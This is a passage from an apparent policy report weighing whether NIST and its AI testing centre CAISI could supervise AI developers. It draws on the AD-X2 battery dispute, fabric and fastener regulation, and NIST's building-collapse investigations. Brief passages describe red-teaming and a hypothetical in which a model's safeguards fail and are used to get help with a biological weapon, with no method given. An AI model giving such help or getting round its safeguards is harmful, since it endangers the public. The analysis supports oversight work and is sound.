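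Independence would have removed only part of the pressure. In the second half of 1951, before Weeks took office, 28 senators and one representative wrote to the Bureau on behalf of Ritchie's distributors, and they could have written to an independent agency just as easily. The Post Office was outside Commerce, and it still gave way in three days. But the Bureau's place in Commerce did allow one cabinet secretary, sympathetic to one company, to withdraw the findings and ask for the director's resignation. President Eisenhower accepted the resignation two days after Astin sent it.

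### How the agency works

NIST still treats the affair as a founding story. Its directors used to hand down a box of AD-X2 encased in clear plastic, which is now in the agency's museum. *The AD-X2 Controversy*, NIST's page for its film about the dispute, presents the affair as a defence of scientific integrity.

The dispute also changed how the Bureau worked. A committee under Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that panels from scientific and engineering societies review each of the Bureau's units every year, and the Bureau soon adopted the practice. The committee also wanted the secretary to share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, so that the scientists could concentrate on science. The Bureau eventually stopped such testing altogether. When CAISI tests a named company's model, it is doing the kind of work its parent agency once abandoned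 as too much trouble, although CAISI usually has the developer's agreement.

The agency already reviewed work internally before AD-X2. In 1948 the head of the battery section revised the 1931 circular, and managers who read his draft before publication decided that the Bureau needed a new document rather than a revision. It came out in January 1951. The delay probably improved the circular, because the new version drew on new experiments and on Army field tests of 200 batteries. But it also left the Bureau relying on a twenty-year-old document while the argument grew.

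NIST now also usually publishes a draft, holds workshops or asks for written comments, and revises the text before issuing the final version. The draft guide on measuring uplift, for example, was open for comment for ninety days. This approach makes sense for an agency that cannot compel anyone, because companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped to shape. But consultation takes time. NIST needed the full two years that Congress had allowed for the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

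NIST applied the same method to AI testing soon after the government announced CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. On 19 December 2023, it asked companies and outside experts for advice on standards for evaluating AI models and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Data & Society, a research group, argued in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) that methods for AI safety were still in dispute, and that NIST's task was therefore to build a consensus on sound ones.

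### The argument over AI safety research

Members of Congress had raised the same worry that month. On 14 December 2023 three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, wrote to the agency's director about the new institute's plans to fund research (Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that findings in AI safety were often self-referential, that the field lacked rigorous criticism, and that researchers disagreed about its scope and basic definitions. Jennifer Huergo, a NIST spokesperson, confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom.

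The members were asking NIST to hold AI safety to the standards of its other work, which was difficult. When the Bureau tested AD-X2 for the FTC, it had studied batteries for more than thirty years, and the head of its battery section had written the standard textbook. Ritchie still kept the argument over its methods going for years. The new institute had no such record, and the companies whose models it meant to test had far more money than Ritchie.

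The federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same need for good methods. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that continued American leadership in AI development required a commitment to "proven and trusted methods" for AI safety, and that the country therefore had to lead in measurement science. On that view, the field's immaturity was a reason to give the work to NIST. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict only if someone needs a binding decision before the methods are ready.

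### Whether this culture suits a supervisor

The official in the earlier example had three weeks before a model's release. NIST took two years to write its framework, but testing a product is a different job and can go faster. The Bureau reported to the FTC on AD-X2 seven weeks after the request in 1950, and in 1952 the result was published seven weeks after Astin's letter set out the terms of the test. The FTC's case took more than two years, partly because it had to hear Ritchie's witnesses. A developer ordered to hold back a model would also expect some kind of hearing, so any agency with the power to give that order would face some of the same delay.

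NIST might find it harder to get used to singling out companies. For decades the Bureau tried to avoid naming brands, and it got into trouble both when it condemned a whole class of products and when it let someone else print a brand's name. A supervisor has to tell a particular company that its product fails, and then defend the decision in public and probably in court.

Scientific caution is a more serious difficulty. The Bureau could show in test after test that AD-X2 had no benefit, but Ritchie could always say that a different test would find one. He won at the FTC because the commission's lawyers had to prove their case. If the law had required him to show that AD-X2 worked, as drug companies must for a new medicine, the Bureau's results would probably have been enough to keep it off the market. The statute set the burden of proof, and a more aggressive scientific culture would not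 have changed it.

If a tester gets an AI model to give practical help with a biological weapon, others can repeat the result, but failed attempts do not prove that the model cannot give such help. NIST's habits should therefore do little to stop it from reporting a dangerous flaw, though they would make it reluctant to certify that a model is safe. Developers could also borrow Thye's argument about practical experience and say that officials learn little about how customers use a model from a test with the safeguards off.

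The case for NIST as a supervisor rests on the same caution and neutrality. The FTC and the Post Office needed the Bureau because they could not judge a battery additive themselves and because the Bureau's scientists had no stake in the result. The 1952 test had safeguards that a company might want from a supervisor. The staff taking the measurements did not know which batteries had the powder, and the manufacturer could send an observer. A developer that has to delay a valuable release would have more reason to accept a finding from people who work like that than from officials whose methods it cannot check.

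It is hard to know how much of this trust would survive if NIST also issued binding orders. Ritchie lobbied for a test while he expected it to favor him, then went to lawyers and senators once the results threatened his business. The Bureau came under attack despite its lack of power, so keeping binding powers away from NIST may protect its neutrality less than one would hope. Still, separating testing from enforcement let Astin truthfully tell the senators that the Bureau had not decided to stop Ritchie's mail. It also let the Academy judge the battery tests without also judging whether the Post Office had treated Ritchie fairly.

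## Flammable fabrics and fasteners: binding rules that Congress placed with Commerce

Fourteen years after the AD-X2 affair, Congress let the Secretary of Commerce set binding fire-safety standards for fabrics, and the Secretary gave the technical work to the National Bureau of Standards. Congress moved the programme to another agency within six years. In 1990 Congress had NIST itself write binding rules for nuts and bolts, but it cut back that law before manufacturers had to comply with its main requirement.

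### From a fixed test to a power to set standards

In the 1940s and early 1950s a number of Americans, many of them children, died in clothes that went up in flames almost at once, such as cowboy suits with fluffy rayon chaps. In 1953 Congress passed the Flammable Fabrics Act, which prohibited the sale of dangerously flammable clothing. According to a history of the law in the Federal Register (2008), Congress adopted a voluntary commercial test to identify such clothing. The test exposed a piece of cloth to a small flame for one second. The worst fabrics failed, but most ordinary cotton nightclothes passed. Congress had written the test into the statute, so only new legislation could update it, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

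Congress fixed that problem with amendments in *Public Law 90-189* (1967), which let the Secretary of Commerce set standards for clothing and furnishings by regulation. Each standard had to address an unreasonable risk of fire and be "reasonable, technologically practicable, and appropriate". The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony to help make those findings. A standard normally took effect after twelve months and exempted goods already in stock. Anyone the standard would harm had sixty days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

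The FTC enforced the standards. It could make companies keep records, and it could go to court to stop sales or to seize and destroy goods. Congress directed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to investigate deaths and injuries from burning fabrics.

The National Bureau of Standards' report to Congress for 1970 describes how the Secretary divided Commerce's share of the work. The Secretary kept the power to adopt final standards, an assistant secretary decided when to start work on one, and the Bureau handled research, test methods and training. The Bureau could recommend a limit on how far a nightgown might burn, but only the Secretary could make the limit binding.

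The programme began slowly. Myron Tribus, who became assistant secretary in April 1969, described its early state at a hearing in September 1970 (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Flammable Fabrics Amendments* (1971)). When he arrived, the Bureau had four people on the project, and the advisory committee required by law had never met. Congress had authorised $1.5 million for the first year but appropriated nothing for the Bureau's part, so the Bureau spent $65,000 of its own budget. HEW was sending Commerce only about 200 accident investigations a year. Tribus said his department had therefore relied mainly on laboratory research, which was sound but slow and expensive.

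### The children's sleepwear standard

On 24 January 1970 Commerce published a finding that children's clothing, including sleepwear, might need a standard. Nightclothes typically caught fire while a child was playing with matches or standing too close to a stove. The Bureau's staff analysed 580 accident reports and found that sleepwear worn by boys of five and under appeared nearly four times as often as their share of the population would predict, and sleepwear worn by girls of the same age more than one and a half times as often.

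The Bureau also had to work out how to test the clothes. Laboratories usually held a flame to the cloth for twelve seconds. The Bureau found that some poorly treated cotton survived this but burned up after a three-second flame, because the longer flame used up the oxygen the cloth needed to burn. Tribus showed the House committee this effect on film. If Commerce had made the usual test compulsory, manufacturers could have complied with it and still sold dangerous nightgowns.

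The proposed standard, published on 17 November 1970, therefore used a three-second flame, then a twelve-second flame if the cloth did not fail. Companies and consumer representatives sent written comments, and Commerce held public hearings in January 1971. The Bureau then changed the test in several ways, which it describes in *The Flammable Fabrics Program*, its report to Congress for 1971. It dropped the twelve-second flame because some light nylon and polyester fabrics failed only by melting, which it did not consider an unreasonable risk. It also narrowed the standard's scope. The proposal could have been read to cover about 750 million yards of fabric a year, of which manufacturers used at most 30 million for children's sleepwear.

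The Bureau rejected other suggestions, including one to test cloth in fairly humid air, as textile laboratories normally did, instead of drying it in an oven first. Damp cloth is harder to burn, and some fabrics that failed in drier air passed at the humidity the laboratories used. To find out how damp children's clothes were, the Bureau had eleven children under five wear cotton undershirts overnight and measured the moisture in the shirts each morning. The shirts were damper than oven-dried cloth but drier than cloth kept in the laboratories' humid air. The Bureau kept the oven drying because a test in that humid air could have passed fabrics that would burn in use.

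The deadline also caused disagreement. Cotton made up more than 90 per cent of the market, most of the clothes were knitted, and nobody yet had a commercial process for making cotton knits flame-resistant. Some in the industry said they would need 31 to 36 months. After factory visits and advice from a consultant, Commerce decided that most companies could comply in 24 months.

Secretary Maurice Stans signed the standard on 27 July 1971, and the Federal Register published it two days later. It took effect on 29 July 1972, but for another year companies could still make sleepwear that failed the test if they put a warning label on it. Commerce took eighteen months to get from its first finding to a binding rule, and three and a half years to require every newly made garment to pass.

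Commerce was less thorough in studying the chemicals that manufacturers would use to meet the standard than the Bureau had been in measuring the fire danger. It relied on the major suppliers' own studies of toxicity and skin reactions, which indicated no significant problem. It estimated that about 200 children a year might develop a rash, at a medical cost of $100 each, compared with 8,000 to 10,000 young children burned in flammable sleepwear at $2,500 each. Those figures made the standard easy to justify. But many manufacturers turned to a flame retardant called Tris, and in 1977 federal regulators banned Tris-treated children's clothing after tests linked the chemical to cancer.

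### Why Congress moved the fabrics programme

By the time Stans signed the sleepwear standard, the programme's future in Commerce was in doubt. In 1967 Congress had created the temporary National Commission on Product Safety to study the dangers of household goods. Its chairman, Arnold Elkind, presented the findings in June 1970 (Senate Committee on Commerce, *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970)). He said that accidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000.

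Elkind complained that Congress had dealt with product safety one product at a time, and that the laws it had passed suffered from needless procedures, weak investigative powers, poorly chosen penalties, "timid administration, and small budgets". He was describing federal safety laws in general, but much of the description fits the fabrics programme that Tribus inherited, which had four staff and an advisory committee that never met. A separate study for the commission had criticised Commerce's procedures under the fabrics law, and Tribus told the House that his department was reconsidering them.

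The commission wanted an independent agency with its own budget, so that safety would not "be lost in the complexities of a larger department". The agency would have all five supervisory powers: it could subpoena documents, inspect factories, set mandatory standards, order recalls and seek fines of $2,000 for each violation. The proposal responded directly to the split in responsibility for fabrics. HEW collected the accident reports, the Bureau designed the test, the Secretary made it binding and the FTC went after violators. If HEW sent too few reports, the Bureau had less evidence for a standard and the FTC eventually had less to enforce.

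The arrangement sometimes worked. The Bureau tested scraps of cloth from accidents and told the FTC when one failed a standard. Twice in 1971, the FTC then began proceedings to get similar goods off the market.

In 1972 Congress largely followed the commission's advice and passed the Consumer Product Safety Act, which created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Kelman (1974) noted in *Regulation by the numbers* that few household products had been regulated for safety until then. The new agency covered nearly all household products. It also took over the fabrics duties of HEW, Commerce and the FTC, according to a note in the published text of the *Flammable Fabrics Act*. The Bureau had no power of its own to lose. Congress told the CPSC to use the Bureau's laboratories as far as practicable and to pay for the work.

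Moving the regulation of fabrics to an independent agency, the CPSC, did not make it fast. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the CPSC "has not been timely" with standards for clothing and upholstered furniture, according to LegiStorm's summary of *Improvements Needed in Administering the Flammable Fabrics Act* (1978). The Bureau was already developing a furniture test in 1971, but a national fire standard for upholstered furniture did not take effect until 2021, after Congress ordered the CPSC to adopt California's. The programme's place in the Commerce Department therefore does not explain the delay.

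### Counterfeit bolts and the law of 1990

A bolt's strength is hard to judge by looking at it, so manufacturers stamp a code on its head. Six short lines, for example, mark an American Grade 8 bolt, a strong type used in heavy machinery. In the 1980s American manufacturers found imported bolts with the Grade 8 mark that were made of a cheaper steel. These bolts might pass an ordinary strength test at room temperature, but they lost strength when they got hot. Some had reached military supplies. A House subcommittee investigated and in 1988 published a report called *The Threat from Substandard Fasteners: Is America Losing Its Grip?*

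Congress responded with the *Fastener Quality Act* (1990), which President George H. W. Bush signed that November. Fasteners had to meet the specifications their sellers claimed for them. The Act required manufacturers to have samples from each batch tested by an accredited laboratory, meaning one that an outside body has found competent. They also had to register the marks they stamped on their products, so that investigators could trace a bad bolt to its maker.

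NIST had a larger role with fasteners than the Bureau had with fabrics, because it made rules as well as advising on them. It already ran a voluntary scheme for accrediting laboratories, and the Act required the Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to set up an accreditation programme for fastener testing, according to *Fastener Quality Act (FQA)*, a government summary of the law. NIST therefore decided which laboratories could do the compulsory tests. Its director also wrote the regulations, under authority delegated by the Secretary.

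Enforcement of the fastener rules went to another part of the department, the Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS. The definitions in title 15, part 280 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, identify the responsible official as the bureau's Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. The bureau already had agents who could build a case against a company and procedures for imposing fines, while NIST had neither. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of Commerce, kept the register of manufacturers' marks.

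### Nine years of delay

NIST did not publish its first full set of rules until September 1996, almost six years after the Act. For part of that time it was waiting for Congress. In March 1996, Congress relaxed some of the requirements that manufacturers and distributors had objected to, in the same law that told federal agencies to prefer private standards.

NIST then expected manufacturers to comply by May 1997, but it postponed the deadline by a year. In April 1998 it added another 60 days, moving the deadline to 26 July, according to IndustryWeek's *Fastener Quality Act Date Extended* (2005). It extended the deadline again that June, in *Implementation of the Fastener Quality Act* (1998). The Act allowed such extensions if there were too few accredited laboratories to test all the fasteners, and American industry uses billions of them a year. Laboratories had little reason to pay for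 accreditation until they were sure that the law would take effect, and each delay presumably made them less sure.

Manufacturing had also changed since Congress began work on the law. The Act relied on tests of finished bolts, but by the mid-1990s many factories instead measured bolts throughout production and adjusted a machine when its output began to drift. Big customers, including the car companies, audited the whole process and thought it a better guarantee than a final test. NIST tried to accommodate this with a rule in the Federal Register (1998) that allowed factories with approved quality systems to register their own inspections during production.

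This did not satisfy the car makers. They told Congress that the law could delay production, and it would have cost them an estimated $330 million a year, according to *Amendments Signed into Law Overhauling Fastener Quality Act*, a client note from the law firm Arent Fox. The Act would have covered more than half of all fasteners sold in the country and required manufacturers, importers and some distributors to keep extensive records and store batches separately. Most of this burden would have fallen on companies not suspected of counterfeiting.

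Aircraft makers also complained because the FAA already approved their parts. In August 1998 Congress exempted certain aircraft fasteners and delayed the rules until the following summer. It also ordered Commerce to report on how manufacturing had changed and whether the law duplicated other regulation (*Public Law 105-234* (1998)). NIST moved its deadline to 1 June 1999.

The department published its report in February 1999. During the five-month study, companies repeatedly named fraud as the main problem for the law to address, according to NIST (1999). Prosecutors had brought fastener cases mostly under laws against cheating the government, so the report recommended changing criminal law to cover fraud between private companies. The companies stood to benefit, since a law against fraud would cost an honest manufacturer much less than compulsory testing. But their focus on fraud was also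 reasonable, because the bolts that alarmed Congress in the 1980s carried false marks, and a supplier willing to fake a mark might fake a test certificate too.

Congress passed the *Fastener Quality Act Amendments Act of 1999* in May, and President Clinton signed it on 8 June, less than a month before companies were due to comply with the old rules, according to NIST's announcement at the time. The amendments removed compulsory testing by accredited laboratories. They also limited the law to bolts, nuts, screws, studs and certain washers that are hardened all the way through and made to a standard that requires a grade mark, according to NIST's fact sheet, *The Major Amendments to the Fastener Quality Act of 1990*. Most of these are covered only if they are at least 6 millimetres, or a quarter of an inch, across. The law no longer covered fasteners sold as part of an assembly, those under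 the FAA's control or those from factories with recognised quality systems. Lying about a covered fastener remained illegal, makers and importers still had to keep records, and the export bureau could still pursue violators.

The fasteners may have improved in the meantime. Commerce Secretary William Daley said in 1999 that the industry had made major improvements since 1990. Quality Digest's *Following the Fastener Quality Act* raised the question of whether the Act had caused them or they would have happened anyway, as factories adopted international quality standards such as ISO 9000. The threat of the Act may have had some effect, because manufacturers spent most of a decade expecting it. There is no good way to separate that effect from the pressure car companies were putting on their suppliers for their own reasons.

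### Which powers NIST held

The table shows who held each of the five supervisory powers in the two programmes. The fastener column describes the system Congress planned in 1990, including testing that never became compulsory.

| Power | Fabrics, 1967 to 1973 | Fasteners, as planned in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Secretary of Commerce and FTC | Commerce, mainly the export bureau |
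| Inspect or test | FTC could order inspections; the Bureau tested samples | Private laboratories accredited by NIST |
| Set binding rules | Secretary of Commerce | NIST, with the export bureau and patent office |
| Stop or recall a product | Courts, at the FTC's request | Courts, at the Attorney General's request |
| Penalise | Courts, in cases the FTC began | Export bureau and courts |

With fabrics, the Bureau held none of the five powers. It ran tests but had no right to enter a factory or demand a sample. With fasteners, NIST held one, the power to set binding rules, and shared it with two other parts of Commerce. The three were still issuing the rules jointly in June 2000, when they published the *Procedures for Implementation of the Fastener Quality Act* (2000) to carry out the amendments. So there is a precedent for NIST making binding rules, but not for NIST enforcing them.

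Congress later gave Commerce power to set conditions on companies that accepted its grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support semiconductor factories in the United States, which Commerce awarded through an office it set up inside NIST. Recipients had to agree not to expand their chipmaking substantially in China and a few other countries for ten years. In September 2023 NIST issued a rule that defined such an expansion and required recipients to report plans for one. Commerce could take back the whole grant if a company broke the agreement. The NIST office could set and help enforce these binding conditions, but only for companies that chose to take the money. CAISI has no comparable sum to offer, and its small budget would be unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to accept a delay.

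### NIST, the law or the industry

The sleepwear standard is good evidence that binding powers can suit NIST, even though it kept so little of either programme. Once the Bureau had staff and money, it found a dangerous flaw in the accepted test, answered the industry's objections with experiments and helped to produce a binding rule in eighteen months. The fabrics programme's early failures had more to do with a lack of money and with departmental officials who gave it little attention. CAISI faces the same risks, as does any small safety office in a large department with other priorities.

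NIST's habits mattered more in the fastener case. It took almost six years to write the rule, which is a long time even though Congress was changing the statute, and it kept consulting and revising while the industry organised against the law. A more forceful regulator might have started with the bolts most likely to kill someone. But NIST could not have fixed the law's problems by itself. Congress had required independent tests for a huge range of products before there were enough laboratories to do them, and it wrote the law to address weak testing when much of the trouble was fraud.

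Industry opposition is also only a partial explanation. Sleepwear manufacturers asked for up to three years to comply and got two, with a warning label required in the second. Car makers got most fasteners exempted from the law. They were richer and better organised, but they also had a better argument, because their own quality systems already did much of what the law was meant to do. The sleepwear companies had to argue against a narrow rule backed by accident reports about burned children. In both cases the companies got further where the statute or the evidence was weak, so the fastener law seems to have failed more because of its design than because of NIST's character.

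A law that required accredited laboratories to test every AI model before release could fail in the same way if Congress made it take effect before there were enough competent testers. A narrower law, limited to the most capable models and a few severe dangers, would be closer to the sleepwear standard. Commerce would probably still need a year or more to turn that law into a rule, so the official who has three weeks before a release would need the rule to be in force already.

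## Building-collapse investigations: compulsory evidence inside NIST

The *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002), passed a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, lets NIST's director order people to hand over documents and testify under oath in investigations of building collapses. NIST cannot write rules in this area, whereas the fastener law let it write binding rules for other offices to enforce. The Act is still in force and is the best evidence that NIST can hold a compulsory power over private parties.

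### What the first World Trade Center inquiry lacked

NIST could already investigate building failures before 2002. A provision from the 1980s, headed *Structural failures* in the U.S. Code, lets it investigate the collapse of any structure the public uses, after consulting local authorities. But it gives investigators no right to enter a site or demand documents.

After the twin towers fell on 11 September 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent a team of engineers led by the American Society of Civil Engineers. New York City was already having the wreckage melted down. Glenn Corbett, a fire scientist, criticised this in testimony reported in CBS News' *Probing Trade Center Collapse*, because the steel might have shown why the towers fell. The engineers had no power to stop the recycling. They also waited almost four months for the blueprints, according to one congressman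 in the House debate of 12 July 2002. The House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2002) reports that they asked for recordings of emergency calls, which might have shown what was happening inside the towers, but did not get them.

FEMA asked NIST to take over the investigation in January 2002. Some NIST officials agreed with victims' families that the agency would need subpoena power. Members of the House also complained that no agency had been clearly in charge, and that the inquiry had started late, had too little money and told the public too little.

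Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, based his bill on the law for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Before passing the bill 338 to 23, the House adopted amendments that Boehlert had negotiated with the White House. One stated that NIST gained no authority to require anyone to adopt a building code. The Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 4687* (2002), a statement of the administration's position, supported the bill with these amendments because they would keep NIST from taking on "an inappropriate regulatory role".

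An early version of the bill authorised $25 million a year for three years, but the final Act lets NIST use only funds it has under other laws.

### How an investigation works

If a hotel collapses and kills sixty people, NIST's director can set up a team that includes at least one NIST employee and some outside experts, within 48 hours if practicable. Its members can enter the site after showing their credentials and a written notice of their authority. They can also go to a scrapyard that has taken some of the beams, test the steel and move it somewhere safe. They can inspect the architect's drawings and the hotel's maintenance records during reasonable hours.

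If the company that supplied the concrete is in another state and refuses to say what it put in the mix, the director can hold a hearing or issue a subpoena, which applies anywhere in the United States. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General, not NIST, may take it to court on the director's behalf. A company that then disobeys the judge can be held in contempt. Boehlert's original bill let the director bring the case, but his amendments gave that decision to the Attorney General, so an administration could choose to leave a subpoena unenforced.

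Congress set no penalty for an owner who refuses to let investigators in. In that case the director would presumably have to use a subpoena or ask the Justice Department for help.

The team's investigation generally takes priority over those of other federal agencies. The exceptions are investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board and, if the Attorney General finds that a crime may have caused the collapse, by law enforcement agencies. In 2022, according to the U.S. Code, Congress gave the team's work priority over civil lawsuits too, and told teams to cooperate with the people suing where practicable.

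### What NIST cannot do with the evidence

Congress told the teams to find the "likely technical cause or causes" of a collapse. The Act does not expressly forbid them to blame anyone, but it does not require them to decide who was negligent. A technical finding can still suggest who was at fault. For example, a finding that a design violated the building code in force at the time fairly clearly implicates the designer.

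The 1980s provision on structural failures bars the use of any part of a team's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so a family suing the architect needs its own engineers. The ban does not mention the beams, drawings or other evidence behind the report, and it does not apply to prosecutors or building regulators. The 2002 Act has no clause like the one against regulatory use in NIST's cybersecurity work. Such a clause would make little sense here, since building regulators are meant to act on NIST's findings.

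Under the Act, NIST must also "promote" and "encourage" the adoption of a team's recommendations, but it cannot require a city to add a stairway to its building code or close a building that has the same defect as one that fell. Of the five supervisory powers, NIST therefore has two, the power to demand information and the power to inspect and test, and both are limited to building failures. It cannot set rules or stop a product, and only a court can punish someone who defies it.

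### The World Trade Center recommendations

The Act applied the new powers to the work NIST had already begun on the September 11 attacks. In June 2005 NIST made 30 recommendations in eight categories, according to FMLink's *NIST urges changes to improve safety of tall buildings* (2005). They affected about 37 national standards, codes and guidelines, by NIST's count.

Many of them went to the International Code Council, a private body whose model codes most American states and cities use as the basis for their own. The council approved a first set of changes in 2007, described in NIST's *First Comprehensive Set of Model Code Changes Adopted*. It then approved 23 changes for the 2009 edition of its codes and, as NIST announced, 17 more for the 2012 edition. Under one of the resulting rules, most new non-residential buildings over 420 feet tall should have an extra exit stairway.

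These figures do not show how many of the 30 recommendations succeeded, because one recommendation can lead to several code changes, and others concerned engineering standards, research or emergency response. The first recommendation called for ways to prevent "progressive collapse", in which a local failure spreads through a building, and NIST (2011) listed the standards for steel, concrete and structural loads among those affected. The model codes also have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, and each state or city can leave out parts.

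Still, that is a good record for an agency that could only recommend. It helped that the council already had a procedure for revising its codes and that local inspectors already enforced them. In the recommendations, NIST said that code-writing bodies take its advice seriously because it is "an objective and impartial technical entity". The code changes give some support to this claim, though it is NIST's view of itself.

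### Champlain Towers South

On 24 June 2021, part of Champlain Towers South, a 40-year-old block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. The cause was not immediately clear, and NIST began investigating within days. Its team considered two dozen explanations, studied the wreckage and old records, interviewed survivors, and built copies of parts of the structure to test.

The team announced its technical findings on 22 June 2026, almost exactly five years after the collapse. According to NIST (2026), the connections between the pool deck and two of the garage columns beneath it failed first, in early June 2021. Other connections carried the extra load for the next three weeks, until they failed too and the deck brought down part of the tower. The original design departed severely from the building codes of the time, and the builders did not fully follow the drawings.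 Corrosion and weight added later made things worse.

As of the June announcement, the investigation team still had to write its final report, with any recommendations for building codes, and the Miami Herald reported that a draft would come first. NIST had planned to publish the draft in 2025. ENR's *NIST Report on Champlain Towers Collapse Delayed to 2026* attributed the delay to difficulties with interviews, access to public records, staffing and complicated tests. NIST's other investigations have taken two and a half to six years, according to the Miami Herald.

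After testing the physical evidence from the Champlain Towers collapse, the NIST team gave it to the Miami-Dade police, ENR reported in *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police*. A company that gives material to NIST therefore cannot assume that NIST will be the only agency to have it.

### How much the subpoenas matter

NIST does not appear to have published a count of the subpoenas it has issued under the Act, so it is hard to say how much its success depends on them. The power can work even when NIST doesn't use it, because an architect who knows that the director can demand the drawings has little reason to refuse a request for them. But people might have cooperated anyway after a disaster that killed 98 of their neighbours, and the difficulties with records in Florida suggest that the power to compel evidence does not always produce it quickly.

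The engineers' experience in New York is better evidence that subpoena power is useful. They had expertise and public sympathy, but a witness told the House Committee on Science that their work had shown the need for subpoenas. Rights to enter the site and move evidence might have helped them even more, since a subpoena can't recover a steel beam that has already been melted down.

### What such a power would give CAISI

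The developer in the earlier example released its model on schedule despite the suspected flaw. Suppose five months later someone uses the flaw to get help making a biological weapon, and forty people die. CAISI can ask the developer what happened, but the developer's lawyers will probably want it to say as little as possible.

If Congress had passed a version of the 2002 Act for AI, CAISI's investigators could go to the developer's offices within two days. They could secure records of the attacker's conversations with the model and a copy of the version he used. Companies routinely delete old records and replace their models, so either might otherwise disappear, as the steel did in New York. The investigators could try the same questions on the saved copy, with different safeguards switched on, to find out which one failed. They could also read the developer's internal test results and question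 its staff under oath about whether anyone had known of the flaw before the release. If the attacker had reached the model through another company's app, they could subpoena that company too.

Voluntary testing does not give CAISI most of this, because a developer that shares a model before release may still keep its internal messages private.

None of it would have helped the official who wanted to delay the release, because the power would begin only after something had gone wrong. The same was true in Surfside, where three weeks passed between the first failures under the pool deck and the collapse. If someone had told NIST about the cracks, it could have offered advice but had no authority to empty the building.

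Congress could let the power apply somewhat earlier. The 2002 Act also covers a building failure that "posed significant potential" for great loss of life, such as the collapse of an empty office block. An AI law could similarly cover near misses, perhaps including cases where police caught the attacker before he hurt anyone. Extending the power to flaws that have so far appeared only in tests would turn it into a right to inspect unreleased models, and Congress would have to say so clearly.

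Speed would be another problem, because the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before a five-year inquiry ended. CAISI would need to publish early findings, and the regular public briefings that the Act requires would help. It might have to leave out the details, since the Act forbids NIST to release information that could endanger the public, which would clearly include an exact account of how to get past the safeguards.

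CAISI's recommendations would also have less enforcement behind them than those from NIST's building investigations. American cities have building codes and inspectors to enforce them, but no comparable system decides whether an AI model is fit to release, so a developer could read CAISI's report and change nothing.

### Whether it would suit a measurement agency

Finding out why something failed is close to NIST's ordinary work. In its World Trade Center investigation, NIST planned to buy floor supports like those in the towers, spray them with fireproofing and expose them to fire. Such tests require accurate measurements and knowledge of materials, but they don't require NIST to decide how safe a building should be or how much its owner should pay for safety. NIST can leave those decisions to others, so the power to compel evidence fits its culture better than writing the fastener rules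 did.

The main objection is that companies might tell CAISI less if it could later investigate them. This matters more for AI than for buildings. An architect may never deal with NIST before a collapse, so an investigation puts little existing cooperation at risk. CAISI depends on a few developers continuing to give it unreleased models, and those developers would be the most likely targets of its subpoenas. They might reasonably worry that a frank remark during testing would be used as evidence two years later.

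The 2002 Act offers AI developers only partial reassurance. NIST must keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential if it is not directly related to the building failure and the director finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering such information. But once a team has reported, anyone can generally request the records it received, except for trade secrets and other legally protected material. Under the same rules, a developer's embarrassing emails might not be protected. Congress could write stronger protections for AI, or CAISI could keep its investigators separate from the staff who test models before release.

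The objection seems valid but manageable. A developer whose model had contributed to many deaths would probably face lawsuits and police inquiries anyway, which could force it to hand over the same emails. It would have more to fear from a tester that could block a profitable upcoming release. An investigative power limited to serious incidents should therefore do less damage to voluntary testing than a power to stop releases, although nobody has tried either power on AI developers through NIST.

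Political pressure could be a more serious weakness. The Act allows but does not require the director to send a team, and the director works for the Secretary of Commerce. Secretary Weeks nearly removed Director Astin over a battery additive. A secretary who wanted to protect an important AI company could press the director not to open an inquiry, which would attract less attention than suppressing its results.

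### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Infosecurity Magazine reported that on November 18, 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would give a similar job to another agency. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and essential services. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the proposal to a series of technology outages.

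The board would look for the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent others. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it could neither make nor enforce rules, and its reviews would not determine civil or criminal liability. In these respects it resembles NIST's building teams. A majority of its members would have to vote to open an investigation, whereas NIST's director can open one alone.

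The bill would set rules for the board's access to information, but the magazine's account does not mention subpoenas. Without them, or some other way to compel evidence, the board could be in the same position as the engineers in New York. The board would also concentrate on significant cyber incidents, so its work would clearly include an attack that used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, but might not include the biological attack in the example.

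## NIST cybersecurity standards that other bodies make compulsory

The recommendations that followed the World Trade Center inquiry gained force because cities already had building codes and inspectors. Similarly, NIST writes cybersecurity documents, and another body with power over an agency or company requires it to follow them. Congress, a regulator or a large customer could do the same with a NIST guide on testing AI models.

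### Federal agencies

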